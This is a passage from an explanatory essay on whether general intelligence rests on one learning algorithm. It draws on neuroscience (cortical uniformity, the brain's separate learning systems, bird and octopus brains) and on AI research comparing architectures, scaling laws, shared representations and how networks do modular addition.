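Marcus and colleagues object that, after nearly forty years, nobody had agreed on what the cortex's one computation was. They suggest that the cortex has many different building blocks, like the instructions built into a computer chip. Their provisional list has ten, from recognizing objects quickly to "variable binding", which temporarily ties a particular item to a general role. Someone who hears "the dog jumped", for example, has to treat "the dog" as the subject.

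Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, went through the list and tried to explain every item with one algorithm. In his account, the cortex builds a great many small models, each of which predicts what the senses will report or which other models will be active. Compatible models can combine, so a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" together make a model of a purple jar. The table gives half of his answers:

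| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects quickly | Visual system | All parts of the cortex do this with their own inputs |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually instead of switching off |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | Every model can include timing |
| Making decisions | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia strengthen patterns that have led to reward |
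| Variable binding | Prefrontal and other higher areas | Models of words combine with models of grammatical roles |

His answers show that ten jobs don't necessarily require ten algorithms, but they don't show that one algorithm could do them all. He had not built such an algorithm, and he said he had not looked into some of the items, including working memory. His explanation of decisions also relies on the basal ganglia, which are outside the cortex. He later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and that he keeps it online only for historical interest.

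The anatomical evidence for several algorithms is more concrete. Marcus and colleagues list many differences between areas:

- Cells in the prefrontal cortex can have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps that receive most incoming signals, as similar cells in the main visual area.
- One class of inhibitory cell makes up about 75% of the inhibitory cells in the main visual area. A different class is the most common in the prefrontal cortex, at about 45%.
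- Most excitatory connections in the cortex get weaker when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help to keep information active.
- In motor cortex, the strongest local connections run from upper layers to lower ones, while sensory areas have prominent connections in the other direction.

Byrnes compares such differences to hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a learning algorithm, such as its step size. He expects that visual cortex connected to the muscles could learn to control movement, but not as well as motor cortex does. The number of spines could easily be a hyperparameter, because it mainly determines how many inputs a cell can combine. A different pattern of connections is harder to treat as one, because it might change the calculation itself.

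How alike two areas appear also depends on what researchers measure. Anatomists long described motor cortex as lacking layer 4, the layer that receives sensory input in other areas, and Marcus and colleagues list this among the differences between cortical areas. But Yamawaki and others, in *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity* (2014), found cells in mouse motor cortex with much the same connections as layer 4 cells elsewhere. Conversely, Marcus and colleagues suggest that areas that look the same under a microscope could differ in their fine wiring because of chemical labels on their cells.

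Marblestone later told Karnofsky that the list was about computations, and that it might have been better to ask how many learning rules there are. He addressed that question in his next paper.

### One rule with many goals

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, propose that much of the learning in the cortex uses one powerful method, which different areas apply to different goals. They express each goal as a cost function, also called a loss function. Evolution would then have to supply the right cost functions in the right order, rather than a separate algorithm for each skill.

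Two brain areas with the same learning rule can learn to do different things with the same signal if their cost functions differ. In a simplified example, each area multiplies the signal x by its own weight w and adjusts w by gradient descent. The first area has to predict the next sound, which is always 2x, so its cost is (wx − 2x)² and w approaches 2. The second has to set a muscle's force, which should always be x/2, so its cost is (wx − x/2)² and w approaches 0.5.

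The rule also has to be efficient. The simplest method is to change one connection slightly, check whether the result improved, and move on to the next. At one connection per second, a single pass through the neocortex's 100 trillion or more connections would take over three million years. Marblestone and colleagues therefore argue that the brain must have a way to estimate each connection's contribution to an error for many connections at once, as backpropagation does.

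Many researchers had thought backpropagation impossible in a real brain, partly because each neuron would have to handle both its ordinary signal and an error signal. Marblestone and colleagues answer that a neuron's branches can act as partly separate compartments, so one could carry the ordinary signal and another the error signal. This makes backpropagation in the cortex plausible but doesn't show that it happens there. Marblestone and colleagues also expect the brain to use simpler methods, such as strengthening connections between cells that are active together.

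Cost functions could also explain why children learn some things early and from few examples. A brain area might first learn to find faces with a crude built-in test, such as two dots above a line. It could then use those faces to learn about expressions, with help from signals about social rewards. Ducklings similarly memorize what their parent looks like and use that memory to guide later learning.

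The fusiform face area, a region that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, could develop through a general learning rule that works within wiring set by genes, rather than through an algorithm of its own. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and others raised monkeys whose human caretakers always wore masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face regions, but they did develop regions that responded to hands, which they saw constantly. The location of the human face region still seems partly fixed in advance. Ratan Murty and others (2020) found that, in people born blind, much the same region responded more strongly when they touched models of faces than when they touched other objects.

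Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on how much information the cost functions contain. The learning method is the same for every area, so if the cost functions are short rules such as "look for two dots above a line", the cortex would have one algorithm by the earlier test of length. If each area needed a long and detailed cost function, most of the learning algorithm would be in those functions, and the cortex would be closer to a collection of algorithms.

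### What newer measurements show

In 2016, Marblestone told Karnofsky that there were no detailed wiring maps for comparing areas of the cortex. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex that included parts of several visual areas. The project had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding and others, 2025) found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, both within and between areas. Sharma and colleagues had seen a rougher version of this pattern in normal visual cortex and in the auditory cortex of their rewired ferrets. The MICrONS finding supports a common principle within the visual system, but the map doesn't include the frontal areas, where Marcus and colleagues expect the largest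 differences.

Another 2025 experiment found two learning rules within the same cells. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama tracked individual connections in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a movement. On the branches near the cell body, connections tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired. On the upper branches, they strengthened if neighboring connections were active at the same time. Preventing cells from firing disrupted only the first kind of change.

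This rules out the simplest version of a common learning rule, in which every connection follows the same formula. A common algorithm could still use both formulas throughout the cortex, since most cells of this type there have both kinds of branch.

### The rest of the brain

Even if the cortex has a single learning algorithm, the brain as a whole probably doesn't. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya argued in 1999 that the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cortex specialize in three different kinds of learning. The hippocampus, which stores new experiences, adds a fourth:

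| Part of the brain | What guides learning | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Patterns in its input and errors in its predictions, according to many theories | Knowledge of objects, words and events |
| Cerebellum | A separate error signal for each small group of cells | Smooth, well-timed movement |
| Basal ganglia | A signal of whether reward was better or worse than expected | Habits and choices |
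| Hippocampus | A single experience can be enough | Memory of particular events |

The cerebellum and the basal ganglia also differ in their wiring. Each main output cell in the cerebellum receives well over 100,000 weak inputs and one very strong one. According to the standard theory, the strong input signals an error and weakens any of the other connections that were active just before it. The basal ganglia instead receive bursts of dopamine, a chemical that reaches many cells at once and so can't carry a separate correction for each cell. The dopamine signal closely resembles the error in temporal-difference learning.

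Brain damage can impair one kind of learning and spare another. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A Neostriatal Habit Learning System in Humans*, asked people to predict rain or sunshine from cards only loosely related to the weather. Patients with amnesia improved at a normal rate but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the basal ganglia's dopamine supply, remembered the session well but barely improved at first. These opposite results are hard to explain by a single learning system that was weaker in both groups.

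These systems may be divided further. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet and others, 2025) found that dopamine in one part of the mouse basal ganglia reflected how unexpected an action was, whether or not it led to reward. This signal could help an animal repeat what it usually does, while the better-known dopamine signal teaches it which actions lead to reward.

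Hawkins tries to reduce the number by treating the hippocampus as the top level of the cortex, but Marblestone says neuroscientists don't agree on this. Marblestone thinks the whole brain may use 20 or 30 basic algorithms, which he considers few enough for people to understand. His figure includes algorithms for processing information as well as for learning, so the number of learning algorithms could be lower.

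General intelligence may not depend on all of the brain's learning systems. A few people born with almost no cerebellum have still learned to walk and talk, though usually late and with some difficulty. Patients who lose the hippocampus on both sides often keep their general knowledge and can still reason, but they can hardly learn new facts, which is a serious loss because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. The human brain therefore looks like a small collection of broad learning systems, and the cortex may be the broadest.

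### Do birds use the same algorithm?

A human brain can't show whether a different algorithm would also have worked. Birds are a useful comparison because they have no six-layered neocortex, and most of the corresponding part of their brain consists of clusters of cells. Yet crows make tools, and western scrub jays that have stolen food will later move their own if another bird watched them hide it. Bird brains are small but densely packed with neurons. Olkowicz and others (2016) counted about twice as many neurons in parrot and songbird brains as in primate brains of the same mass.

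The anatomist Harvey Karten proposed in the 1960s that birds have much the same circuit as mammals, with similar cells and connections arranged in clusters instead of layers. Dugas-Ford and others (2012) supported this by finding that some genes typical of the cortex's input and output layers are also active in the matching clusters in birds. Stacho, Herold and others (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, traced nerve fibers in pigeons and barn owls. In the sensory regions, the fibers ran in two directions at right angles, much like the layers and columns of the cortex, and the same local circuit repeated across the tissue.

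Two papers published together in 2025 suggest that at least some of this similarity evolved separately. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and others compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. The cells of matching sensory circuits formed at different times and places in each animal, and their gene activity diverged early. Zaremba and others compared cell types in adult and developing brains and found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory cell, while many excitatory cells have diverged. They also found that two bird brain regions with different origins became more alike as they matured.

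The 2025 studies count against the claim about ancestry in Karten's proposal, but they don't show that adult birds and mammals learn differently. If the two groups' circuits evolved separately and still ended up with a similar plan, there may be only a few good ways to build such a circuit, which would favor a single algorithm over several alternatives.

The basal ganglia are a clearer case of a shared algorithm, because birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar and others (2016) played distorted sounds to zebra finches as they sang. Dopamine cells became less active when a note sounded worse than the bird had reason to expect, and more active when it sounded better. Dopamine cells in mammals respond in much the same way to food and other rewards.

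For the rest of the forebrain, the comparison depends on how strictly "the same algorithm" is defined. Anatomy can show that two circuits could carry out similar steps, but not that their connections change by the same rule. A better test would track individual connections in birds, as Wright and colleagues did in mice, and compare how quickly both kinds of animal improve as tasks get harder.

### Octopuses are a harder case

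The octopus is a better candidate for a real alternative, because its last common ancestor with mammals and birds had a very simple nervous system. About two thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, which can carry out many movements without detailed instructions from the brain. Octopuses learn by trial and error and can find their way through mazes. An octopus without its vertical lobe, an area important for memory, can still see and hunt but has trouble learning to avoid something that has hurt it.

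Bidel, Meirovitch and others mapped part of the octopus's vertical lobe in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (2023). About 1.8 million fibers bring signals to about 25 million cells, and nearly 90% of those cells receive input from only one fiber. By contrast, a cell in the mammalian cortex typically receives thousands of inputs. The octopus connections strengthen with use, as many do in mammals, but partly through different chemical processes.

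In the octopus, many small cells spread the incoming signals out, and far fewer large cells collect the results. The cerebellum and the mushroom bodies, which insects use to learn smells, have a similar layout. This layout makes it easier to store separate memories without mixing them up, which may be why it evolved more than once. The octopus might therefore learn in a way already known from other animals, even though its circuit is unfamiliar.

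The comparison can't show whether an octopus's way of learning could support human-level intelligence. Most octopuses live only a year or two, receive no parental care after hatching and die soon after breeding. Even with an excellent learning algorithm, an octopus would have little time to learn, and each generation would have to start without anything the last one had learned.

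## Do today's AI systems point to a single recipe?

AI systems allow a kind of experiment that is impossible with an octopus. Researchers can train two networks that differ in one respect on the same data, which is close to raising the same animal twice with one part of its brain changed.

The leading systems of 2026 share a broad method. Developers pretrain a large neural network to predict text and other data, then use RL to reward it for good answers and completed tasks. If everything that works is a version of this recipe, general intelligence may have only one practical algorithm. But the systems may also be similar because developers copied one another.

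### One thing that works

In an online forum exchange, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he would be "highly surprised" if several essentially different algorithms could achieve general intelligence. He calls the methods that have worked so far "minor variants on a single thing that works", namely RL on top of a pretrained transformer. He thinks the past decade has shown that a network's architecture matters very little compared with data and computation. He adds to this recipe a form of RL that can handle long tasks and learn from little data in unfamiliar fields.

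Another participant thought there might be one to three algorithms that could scale up indefinitely, with one more likely than three. That estimate applied only to ordinary computers. Reversible computers, which would in principle give off far less heat, might make many more algorithms practical. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that new hardware would change the kind of algorithm people would want to run.

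He also thinks that many approaches to AI look promising in advance, but only one turns out to work. Similarly, someone in a room with five closed doors may reasonably think that any of them could lead outside. If only one does, the other four seemed possible because the person didn't know which door it was.

The weakness of this argument is that researchers stop trying other approaches once they find one that works. Two years of neglect would not be good evidence against an approach, unlike twenty years of failure despite heavy investment.

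His other reason is that computation is universal, meaning that any ordinary computer can imitate any other. One system could therefore probably run every learning algorithm, but as Levin's search shows, a universal system can still be inefficient. Gietelink Oldenziel concedes that a lot depends on what "essentially different" means. Here too, the useful standards are efficient conversion and scaling.

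### Rival architectures on the same budget

Transformers keep a record of every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and look back at it through attention. Recurrent networks read the tokens in order and keep only a summary of fixed size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared a transformer, a modern recurrent network, and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. They used the same training data and optimizer settings for all three, with networks of 60 million to 1 billion weights and five amounts of data for each size. They then fitted this formula to each architecture's prediction error:

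error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β determine how fast the rest of the error falls with scale, while A and B determine how large it is at a given scale.

The exponents were statistically indistinguishable across the three architectures. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Error falls so slowly with data that, if the other terms are equal, this 12% difference means the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens to reach the same error. Merrill and colleagues project that it needs 1.3 times as many at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, although 70 billion is far outside the range they fitted. They also trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights, which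 matched a similar transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after 49% fewer tokens.

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks that resemble the systems studied in control theory. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a large comparison in which a hybrid of state-space layers and attention beat transformers on every standard benchmark tested. Researchers don't yet know how far pure state-space models can scale.

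In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that recurrent xLSTM networks, which don't use attention, had lower error than transformers at every level of computation they tested. The comparison covered 672 training runs and more than four orders of magnitude of computation. Recurrence takes less computation than attention on long texts, so the same amount of computation can train a larger network. When Beck and colleagues plotted error against size, the best networks of both kinds fell close to a single line, which suggests that xLSTM's advantage comes mostly from needing less computation for a given size. Three of the five authors are affiliated with NXAI, a company that works on xLSTM, so an independent comparison would be useful.

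Diffusion language models write less like transformers. They start with hidden words and fill them in, several at a time and not necessarily from left to right. Nie and others had estimated that such a model needs about 16 times as much training computation as a left-to-right model. To check this figure, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The ratio was 17.8 with the older scoring method and 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in words.

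Newer designs divide the text into blocks and write them in order, using diffusion only inside each block. With the best design, the gap was a factor of 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of eight and 3.0 for blocks of four. A block of one token would amount to ordinary left-to-right prediction, so part of the gap closed because the diffusion models became more like left-to-right models. Error fell at nearly the same rate in all ten variants, with exponents between 0.062 and 0.066.

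Diffusion models can outperform left-to-right models when text is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which they eventually did so after both kinds of model trained many times on the same limited text. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that one type of diffusion might also scale better in general, but its scaling runs used networks with at most 570 million weights.

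For images, the main alternative to the transformer is the convolutional network. Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that convolutional networks did about as well as transformers when both were pretrained with similar amounts of computation.

### When architecture does matter

These results fit the claim that architecture matters little, but results for the LSTM do not. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, was a leading design for language before the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The paper extrapolates to a gap of about 77 times at the level of computation typical of 2017. By contrast, undoing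 several later improvements to the transformer made it less efficient by a roughly constant factor.

| Compared with a transformer or left-to-right model | Resources needed for the same error | Rate of improvement with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer tokens | Indistinguishable |
| Diffusion (Wang and colleagues) | 3.0 to 17.8 times more computation | Nearly the same |
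| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9 to 29 times more computation | Slower |

Gundlach and colleagues used small networks, with at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 77 is uncertain. But if the trend is real, the LSTM and the transformer are different algorithms when judged by how they scale, while the transformer and the newer hybrids are not. Architecture apparently matters much less once a design is good enough.

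Even good designs can be suited to different kinds of task. To find a ball hidden under one of three cups after many swaps, a network has to track a changing state. To look up one entry in a long list, it has to remember everything, but nothing changes. Merrill and colleagues tested both abilities with short pieces of code. The recurrent network followed long series of changes almost perfectly, while the transformer got rapidly worse as the series grew. The transformer was nearly perfect on the lists, but the recurrent network fell to 68% with 128 entries, where guessing would give 50%. Only the hybrid remained reliable when a task combined the two.

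The recurrent network fails because its memory is limited. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer can store 512 mebibytes, while a recurrent layer in the hybrid stores about one. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that, on one family of tasks, a state-space model must be exponentially wider than a transformer to learn equally well. Ordinary text contains too few such tasks for this difference to appear in the average error. A transformer can partly avoid its own weakness by writing down intermediate results, which takes longer but does not require a new architecture.

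All of these language-model experiments changed only the network. Every network learned by gradient descent to predict missing or future words. The results therefore support the view that the recipe works with many networks, but they can't show whether a system could learn without gradient descent or without prediction.

### Why developers might agree

Different learners may improve at similar rates because of the data they train on. Gundlach and colleagues note that theoretical work often treats properties of the data as the main cause of scaling behavior. If common patterns in text are easy to learn and rare ones are hard, quite different learners could improve at about the same rate on the same text. Their equal exponents would then be due more to the structure of language than to similarities between the learners.

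Hardware also limits what developers try. Classical recurrent networks must process text one step at a time, which wastes a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once. Modern recurrent networks became competitive partly because their designers found a form of recurrence that can run in parallel during training. Wang and colleagues chose their block sizes to suit the graphics processor, which can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from memory. An algorithm poorly suited to today's chips might never get a fair test.

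Today's AI systems may also resemble one another because of fashion. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames a "monoculture" in which laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk trying something different. Similarly, RLDiscover's searches may have agreed on similar loss functions because they shared a language model.

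None of this proves that a neglected alternative would have worked. Investors have strong reasons to fund a method that would save even half of a training budget, and developers have adopted the hybrids, which shows that they accept new designs when the savings are large enough. But the hybrids change one part of an existing system. A team that replaced gradient descent would also have to replace much of the software, hardware and experience built around it, and its first attempts would compete with methods that thousands of people have already improved. Agreement among laboratories is therefore much better evidence against close rivals of the transformer than against distant ones.

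### Do different networks represent the world alike?

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, the activity levels of its artificial neurons. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and others, 2024) proposes that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the claim as networks converging on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input.

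Researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. They don't match the lists number by number, because the fifth neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another. Suppose an image network places a picture of a cat closest to pictures of a dog, a fox and a tiger. A language network, given captions of the same pictures, places the cat closest to the dog, the tiger and a mouse. Two of the three neighbors match, so the score for the cat is two thirds. The score for the two networks is the average over all the pictures. Global measures instead compare the whole pattern of similarities at once.

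*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without agreeing more. One cause is that researchers often compare many pairs of layers and combine the results, for instance by reporting the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of a cat might be paired with the other's representation of a bicycle, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which inputs were neighbors, but not about how far apart the neighbors were.

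Whether this counts as convergence depends on the standard for a match, as it does for algorithms. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that under a loose enough standard, almost any two representations match on a small sample, while a standard that requires equal distances is too strict for networks of different widths. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may be accidental correlation, and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

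The surviving agreement is also weak evidence for a single learning algorithm. Cats resemble tigers more than bicycles, so any competent learner should place cats closer to tigers. If very different learners all found the same neighbors, that would suggest several algorithms can discover the same facts, which is closer to the opposite of Gietelink Oldenziel's view.

### Two ways to add on a clock

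Networks that give the same answers may calculate them differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that small networks learn for such sums.

Both methods place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart for a 12-hour clock. The "clock" method adds the angles. For 8 + 6, it adds 240 degrees and 180 degrees to get 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

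The "pizza" method starts with the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 8 and 2, because the point halfway between them is the center, which has no direction to double.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives formulas for the score that each method assigns to a possible answer c. If a and b stand for the angles of the two numbers, and c for the angle of the answer, the formulas for this circle are:

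Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

A pizza network makes up for this by using several circles with different spacing, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on at least one other. Researchers can also test which method a network uses. If its scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are, it is probably using the pizza method.

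Which method a network learns depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention, and a small change in either can make it learn the other method. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method side by side, and others learn methods that don't use circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem can identify an hour on a 12-hour clock from two remainders. If the hour leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, because 5, 8 and 11 leave other remainders. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer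 gets strong support from all the groups. The clock and the pizza therefore count as the same algorithm only if we compare their overall plan and ignore the differences in their steps.

### One training rule, many procedures

The clock and pizza networks both learned the same kind of task by gradient descent, so one training rule produced two procedures. Similarly, AlphaZero's training algorithm produced separate players for chess and Go.

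Language models show the same thing on a larger scale. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, none of which is enough alone. For example, a rule might respond only when one of the numbers is in a certain range. The correct answer is the one that the most rules support. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the total was near 92, another calculated from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95.

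This picture resembles Minsky's many simple agents, even though a single training procedure produced all the rules. So even if a training program is short, the trained system may not be simple, and one principle may not explain everything it does.

Even the training part of the recipe may not be a single algorithm, because the feedback comes from prediction errors in pretraining and from rewards in reinforcement learning. Both stages usually adjust the same weights by the same kind of gradient step, much as Marblestone and colleagues imagine one learning rule in the cortex serving many cost functions. The stages also share most of their code, so the recipe is close to one algorithm when judged by length. Training also produces in-context learning, a further way of learning that nobody programmed.

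### LeCun's alternative

All of this assumes that the recipe can reach general intelligence, which LeCun denies. He calls large language models a dead end on the way there, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He has founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build something else. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his argument that large language models seem smart only because they handle language well.

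LeCun argues that text alone can never produce human-level AI, partly by comparing amounts of data. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

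The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned from data, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a moment earlier. People blind from birth receive no visual data and still become generally intelligent, although they learn from touch, sound and their own actions. The argument also concerns training on text alone, and the recipe allows developers to train the same kind of network on video.

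His other objection is to the recipe itself. He says that a system can't act sensibly unless it can predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models can't do this. He wants "world models" that learn how the physical world behaves, along with lasting memory and the ability to plan. He also thinks that training a system to generate its data works for language but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video. A system that has to predict how every leaf moves on a windy day uses most of its capacity on details that nobody could predict. He points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can, as evidence that something is missing. Robots do have this weakness, but that doesn't show that more training of the present kind couldn't remove it.

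If LeCun's approach succeeded, Gietelink Oldenziel could still call it a minor variant, since a world model also learns by prediction. That would make his claim almost impossible to refute. Deciding in advance what a second route must achieve would be more informative. A rival system would have to learn and act well across at least as wide a range of tasks as the best systems built with the current recipe, including unfamiliar tasks. It could not get its knowledge by imitating those systems, because it would then depend on the first route. Its way of learning would also have to differ by more than a constant saving in data or computation.

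The hybrid and diffusion models fail the last of these conditions, and AIXI fails the first because nobody can run it. LeCun's system might qualify if it chose its actions by planning with its world model instead of by RL-trained habits, and if this let it master new tasks from far less experience. The human brain already meets the first two conditions. One participant in another forum discussion thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a large predictive model, and that language models mainly lack the rest of the brain. If that is right, the brain may be an older version of the same recipe, unless the cortex corrects its connections by some method unlike gradient descent, in which case the brain is a second recipe.
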